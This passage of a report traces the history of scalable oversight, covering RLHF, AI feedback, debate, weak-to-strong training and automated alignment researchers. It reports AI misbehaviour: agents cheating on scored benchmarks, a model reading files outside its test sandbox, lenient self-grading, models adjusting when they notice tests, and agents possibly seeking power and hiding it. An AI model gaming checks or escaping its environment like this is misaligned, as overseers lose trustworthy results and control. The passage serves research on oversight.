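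Anthropic then gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the assessment and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos 5 replied that the draft was accurate but omitted two observations related to a reported incident and some known gaps in the tests. Anthropic published this review along with its own reply. Outsiders could not compare the draft with the internal record themselves, so the review gives them an additional check if they trust Mythos 5.

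The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to do so. If a lenient model grades its successor's training data, training may reinforce the successor's faults. In another case, an outside partner, rather than Anthropic's internal evaluations, found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside the test's isolated environment. The partner investigated and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Related models can share faults, which makes an older model a weaker check on a newer one.

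This practice resembles recursive reward modeling more closely than Constitutional AI does. A model from one generation helps people evaluate the next, and people make the final decision. But the reviews described in the card help people assess a model after most of its training, whereas in recursive reward modeling the assisted judgments are the training signal.

### Superalignment and weak teachers

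In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its plan, which differed somewhat from the 2018 proposals, was to first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one.

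Under this plan, oversight only had to work up to the point where people could trust that researcher, which would then help with the harder problems. The team expected methods like debate and recursive reward modeling to provide much of the training signal, but did not assume they would scale indefinitely. It also planned to use interpretability, adversarial testing and other methods. It wanted to find out, among other things, whether a capable model could sneak harmful code past a motivated person who had help from an equally capable model. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left and before its planned four years were up.

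This team produced CriticGPT and also *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which tested how much a strong model could learn from a weaker supervisor, rather than giving the supervisor more help. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, far better than its supervisor. It recovered much less of its full ability when it learned to predict preferences from ChatGPT's training data, the task that matters most for RLHF.

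The weak model stands for people, and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do. A common measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here w is the weak teacher's score, s is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and c is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. If w is 60%, s is 75% and c is 80%, the strong model has recovered 0.75 of the gap between w and c.

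Weak-to-strong training fails the test of reach by design, because it does not improve the supervisor. It relies on the strong model already having the right concept, so that imperfect labels are enough to get the model to apply it. This might work for a concept like "a correct proof". There is less reason to trust it if people's labels contain a consistent mistake, because a strong model could learn to predict the mistake.

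### Automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the same problem to test whether models could do alignment research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had access to a place to run code, a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any method they submitted. The weak teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model about 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, the models reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

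The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on programming (0.47). The next best helped on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. That was a single early trial, but it suggests that the method the models had found was specific to the small networks they were working on.

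Some copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to assess and read off the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It could do this, and calculate a PGR at all, because it had the correct answers. A laboratory supervising a model beyond human ability would have neither the ceiling c nor an easy way to recognize cheating.

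A larger study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The program measured the share of the possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 5% would score 32%, while the ordinary average would be 55%, so agents could not score well if they neglected one benchmark.

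The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had around 150 scored attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct contest. The result is better evidence that many attempts can make up for limited judgment about which idea to try, as long as the attempts are scored reliably.

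The experiment most relevant to the test of repetition had an older model train a newer one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

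The result is impressive for so little data, but the comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it was improving its score on the same audit used to compare the models. The two models were also close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

People did not have to judge these methods because each was scored on benchmarks. The agents wrote a short paper about each method before seeing its results, so that a person could follow it, but 1,601 papers are a lot for people to read. People exercised authority mostly by choosing and checking the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues noted that rare or new failures have no benchmark, and that failures which appear only over days of work would take far longer to measure. They also detected cheating in 2.4% of attempts,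 most often an agent resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. They cited a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets their errors through.

Automating research on those tasks would again require reliable judgments about work that is hard to check, and the models in the TASTE study could not yet make them. People might therefore need something like debate or recursive reward modeling before they could trust a fully automated alignment researcher to improve those methods.

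### Descendants or substitutes

These methods can reasonably be called partial descendants of the 2018 proposals. Jain and colleagues list Constitutional AI beside debate and AI critics as a form of amplified oversight. Models now write critiques, break judgments into parts and help evaluate their successors, all of which the older papers suggested. Bai and colleagues did not want to remove people permanently either, and wrote that their longer-term goal was to make human supervision as effective as possible.

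Critics of this view can answer that AI feedback did not borrow the parts that made the original proposals scalable. A model that labels answers on its own has neither the improving judge of amplification nor the opponent of debate, so its labels are only as good as its existing judgment.

The critics have the stronger case on RLAIF, because the experiments that support it show a model matching human labels on tasks where human labels were already good. Rubrics and model-assisted reviews come closer to the original aim because they can help a person apply expert knowledge or review a very large record. But the evidence for them is limited to criteria that an expert could write or transcripts that a person could have read with enough time.

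Laboratories could reasonably reply that most of the behavior they train can still be judged by humans, so they have not needed methods for supervising behavior that humans cannot judge. That would explain why cheap labels came first, but it would also leave laboratories without a tested method when they need one.

### Use and disclosure

During 2026, Anthropic stopped naming RLHF and AI feedback in its system cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the training section of November's card under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". But Anthropic had explained in January that Claude ranks possible answers for use in training, which is a form of AI feedback. The shorter descriptions are therefore not evidence that Anthropic has stopped using AI feedback.

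The same caution applies to debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. No leading laboratory has reported using the full version of any of them to train a model it sells, but laboratories that no longer name their standard methods might not disclose an unusual one either. Google DeepMind presented its debate experiment as research on a fairly small model, with problems still to solve, which is some evidence that debate was not an established production method there.

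The evidence that a developer did not use iterated amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling is strongest when the developer publishes its training recipe. The training stages that Meta and DeepSeek describe for Llama 3 and R1 include human preferences, model judgments and automatic checks, but none of these three proposals. Other models helped supervise GPT-6 Astra's training, but their role is harder to classify. They may have labeled answers, applied rubrics, monitored for cheating or helped people make judgments they could not have made alone, and only the last would pass the test of reach.

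## Why preference learning spread and whether that helped safety

No laboratory appears to have published a full account of why it adopted RLHF and left iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as research projects. Researchers have proposed, or left evidence for, six main explanations. Most of the facts behind these explanations are documented, but the claim that a particular fact changed what the laboratories did is usually an inference.

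### Better products from ordinary judgments

The InstructGPT experiments documented that RLHF improved OpenAI's language models soon after the company tried it on customers' requests. Researchers working on the other three methods had no comparable result to show a product team. This presumably persuaded other companies to copy OpenAI.

Christiano himself wrote in early 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT models in its API without reinforcement learning, which supports his view. The prospect of better products therefore explains why companies collected human feedback, but it doesn't explain as well why they used reinforcement learning to apply it.

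People could also judge most of the early tasks, such as Atari clips and short summaries, without help. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. A company that can do this has little reason to pay for help with judging.

That last step is an inference, and the errors that CriticGPT found in ChatGPT's training data are evidence against it, because they show that labelers already needed help by 2024. Companies may have underestimated this need, because an error that no labeler notices does not lower a response's rating.

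### Waiting for language models

The best-documented explanation is that amplification and debate needed language models that did not exist in 2018. The researchers wrote this at the time, and for that reason tested their ideas on number puzzles and handwritten digits. Christiano later called his timing a big miscalculation. He had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was off by a factor of about 100.

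Irving described a similar delay in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026). Debates in the original proposal were meant to run for perhaps dozens of rounds, but models could not manage more than two until about the start of 2025. He said that current versions of debate are much simpler than the original, and that nobody should expect them to have all its properties.

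The earlier weakness of models cannot explain why laboratories still have not adopted these methods now that models are strong, or why so few researchers ran experiments with human debaters, which needed no models. Irving and Askell called for such experiments in 2019, and Barnes ran some at OpenAI. Irving said he then failed to get similar work started at DeepMind, and hardly anyone did it elsewhere. He regrets this because he thinks the field lost several years of possible progress.

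### Cost, weak results and automatic checks

Debate training needs a critic and a judge for every answer, and recursive reward modeling needs trained assistants before the main training begins. Both methods therefore cost more than ordinary RLHF, and their measured gains are mostly small or mixed. A company could reasonably have rejected them for this reason, but most of the results appeared between 2022 and 2026, so they cannot explain decisions made earlier.

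Leike has come closest to describing what happened inside a laboratory. He wrote that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, without making much progress. The researchers did not really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels do not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve. Leike did not name the techniques, so his account is evidence about scalable oversight in general rather than debate in particular.

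Even the encouraging results are hard to rely on. In the 2024 study by Khan's group, software checked whether a debater's quotations came from the story, which the judge could not see. Irving pointed out that honest debaters still won when the researchers turned this check off, although a skilled liar should then have been able to invent quotations. He suggested that the models were bad at lying, preferred to tell the truth, or gave themselves away. In any of these cases, the experiment would provide little evidence about a model that lies well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, and which gaps in that argument researchers still have to close.

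Automatic checks may have reduced the demand for better human judgment, since they let laboratories improve models' mathematics and programming without it. This is also an inference, and it applies mainly to the period since 2024. The checks don't cover tasks without clear right answers, but laboratories have found other ways to train on those. Irving said in June 2026 that companies were already using model-written critiques to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks.

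Leike also described ways to automate alignment research without first teaching models to judge which ideas are good. Researchers could let models try many ideas, including ones an expert would dismiss, and then filter the findings. They could also have models replicate the most interesting results many times. If these workarounds are good enough, a laboratory can put off finding a reliable way to judge ideas.

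### The people who moved

Several of the researchers who wrote the proposals later changed jobs. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, according to TIME. Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute and in 2026 co-founded a nonprofit called Resolution. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic.

These moves probably interrupted some projects, but RLHF kept spreading even though it lost many of the same people. Christiano's colleagues were already applying RLHF to products when he left, while debate and amplification had no similar team to continue them. He had also come to doubt the original form of amplification years earlier, so its difficulties may have led to his move to theory rather than resulted from it.

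Weak language models are therefore the best explanation for the period up to about 2022. Since then, disappointing results and the fact that people can still judge most outputs seem more important than the departures.

### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Some AI safety researchers think that RLHF did more harm than good, because it made models more profitable and so brought dangerous ones closer. Christiano responded in early 2023 by defending his work between 2017 and 2020. He mainly argued that researchers can make little progress on hard alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. A working system would let researchers observe its failures and motivate them to find fixes.

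He also argued that debate and recursive reward modeling, like RLHF, train a model on the judgments of an expensive evaluator, so researchers had to get that working first. Building RLHF also taught them how to turn a theoretical proposal into a working system, experience that Christiano thought was missing from Yudkowsky's criticism. He thought some of the plans that Yudkowsky dismissed as too complicated were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

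Christiano was confident that companies would eventually have developed RLHF without him. He also thought that holding it back could backfire, because people would underestimate what models could do and investment would jump when they found out. He preferred that training the first transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he thought an early delay would gain little.

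In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called them wild guesses, and they cover only his own contribution, not the full effect of RLHF.

One commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters. This applies to both the harm and the benefit, and the size of each depends on how much sooner RLHF arrived.

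Christiano thought a different objection was the most compelling. Most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work with smaller models. This objection weakens his main argument, because an early start on RLHF is worth less if nobody can build on it for years.

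### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about the commercial effect. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought it had removed a bottleneck to turning language models into products. Earlier chatbots had failed mainly because companies could not stop them from saying embarrassing things, and Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over this than writing example conversations did. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that most of this effect came from RLHF.

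Christiano answered that supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly with users, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it when the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected people to notice the improvement eventually no matter what OpenAI did, probably when GPT-4 came out.

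They came closer to agreeing about investment. Habryka estimated that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5%. Christiano, who had assumed a narrower definition of investment, said he would probably accept an increase of that size. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly toward AGI and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Both guesses cover the effect of the whole release, so RLHF's share depends on how well ChatGPT would have done without it.

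The best available comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with it. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Others replied that tests on ordinary tasks show little about how a model behaves when thousands of users try to provoke it, which is what worries a large company.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began insulting and threatening users. Habryka took this as evidence for his view, because one commenter had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But another commenter pointed out that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly.

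Christiano has the better case that RLHF was not the only important change, since ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, new conversational training data, and a free public website. Habryka's point about control is harder to dismiss, because a company will withdraw a chatbot that regularly embarrasses it. Nobody released a version of ChatGPT identical except for the reinforcement learning, so how much RLHF mattered remains an open question. Christiano's alternative would still have used human feedback, since people would have had to write or select the good dialogues.

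It is also uncertain how soon someone else would have used RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good through his own work on reinforcement learning. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. DeepMind had in fact trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback in 2022, but Irving worked on that project. By the time companies without such links adopted RLHF, they could read OpenAI's papers and see ChatGPT's success, so their adoption does not show when they would have invented it themselves.

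### Does RLHF hide problems?

Critics also argued that RLHF removes behavior that looks bad and leaves behavior that only looks good, so developers might feel safe and stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano accepted that some outputs look fine but are bad. He replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, or train a model with a weak evaluator and have a stronger one check the results. He also doubted that visible problems would push companies toward deep solutions, because companies could hide most of the same problems with cruder methods.

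The programming experiment by Wen's group supports both sides. RLHF made faulty programs harder for people to spot, as the critics feared. But the researchers could measure this effect because they had a stronger check than the one used in training, much as Christiano had suggested. Researchers can measure the problem this way only while they have a stronger check.

Models that recognize tests make hidden problems harder to find. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, as Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). Leike was less worried in January, at least about Anthropic's models. His team had removed a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware and better behaved.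 He concluded that this awareness somewhat affected the test results but could not explain most of the improvement. Neither attributed the problem specifically to training on human preferences.

Some critics do not think RLHF was an advance. In another exchange on LessWrong, one of them compared it to training an animal with food and called it the oldest idea in reinforcement learning, but considered debate real progress. The other participant replied that rewards based on human feedback can withstand more optimization than earlier rewards before they produce unintended results. This participant thought the important question was whether better versions of RLHF, together with debate, could withstand enough optimization to automate most alignment research.

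### What the proposals' authors say now

Leike's recent statements support the view that RLHF gave alignment researchers something practical to work on. In a May 2026 post on X, copied in traeai's *Jan Leike on X*, he recalled that perhaps a dozen people had worked on alignment when he started more than ten years earlier, mostly as a side project. He wrote that RLHF on language models had made the work "a lot more practical". Anthropic's automated audits found large improvements between its models of May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of misbehavior, in which models acting as agents turned against their users' interests.

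Others agree that today's models behave fairly well but don't think the main problem is solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. These judgments concern models whose work people can mostly still check. They support the claim that basic methods fix basic problems, but few of RLHF's critics denied that claim.

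Christiano has become more worried. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that developers train agents through reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can", and that this could motivate them to seek power and hide what they have done. Recent incidents had convinced him that the danger was more than theoretical. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He was not expressing regret about learning from human preferences, since his criticism applies to rewards from any source, including automatic checks.

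He also expects powerful AI much sooner than he used to. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* (2023), he gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down. This change in his forecast does not test his estimate that his own work brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, because many other things sped up AI. But it does make lost time matter more. One of his reasons for not worrying about an extra week was that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, and far more are now.

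Christiano's defense of RLHF also depended on researchers later solving the harder problems. He still thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He told an audience in Toronto that nobody had yet shown that weaker models can effectively supervise stronger ones, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026). Irving said that AI developers had done hardly any work on obfuscated arguments, the main theoretical obstacle to debate. RLHF did supply the tools for later experiments with critics and debate, as Christiano had hoped, but its success did not lead companies to put nearly as much effort into the harder problems.

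Irving and his colleagues at Resolution now have a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and scalable oversight is one of the areas they plan to study. The old disagreement with Yudkowsky also continues. In a public debate in August 2026, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signaled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*).

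Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about AI escaping human control than about a handful of companies using it to gain power over everyone else. He thinks better oversight methods could make the outcome worse, because a company that could fully control a superintelligent system would have more power to abuse.
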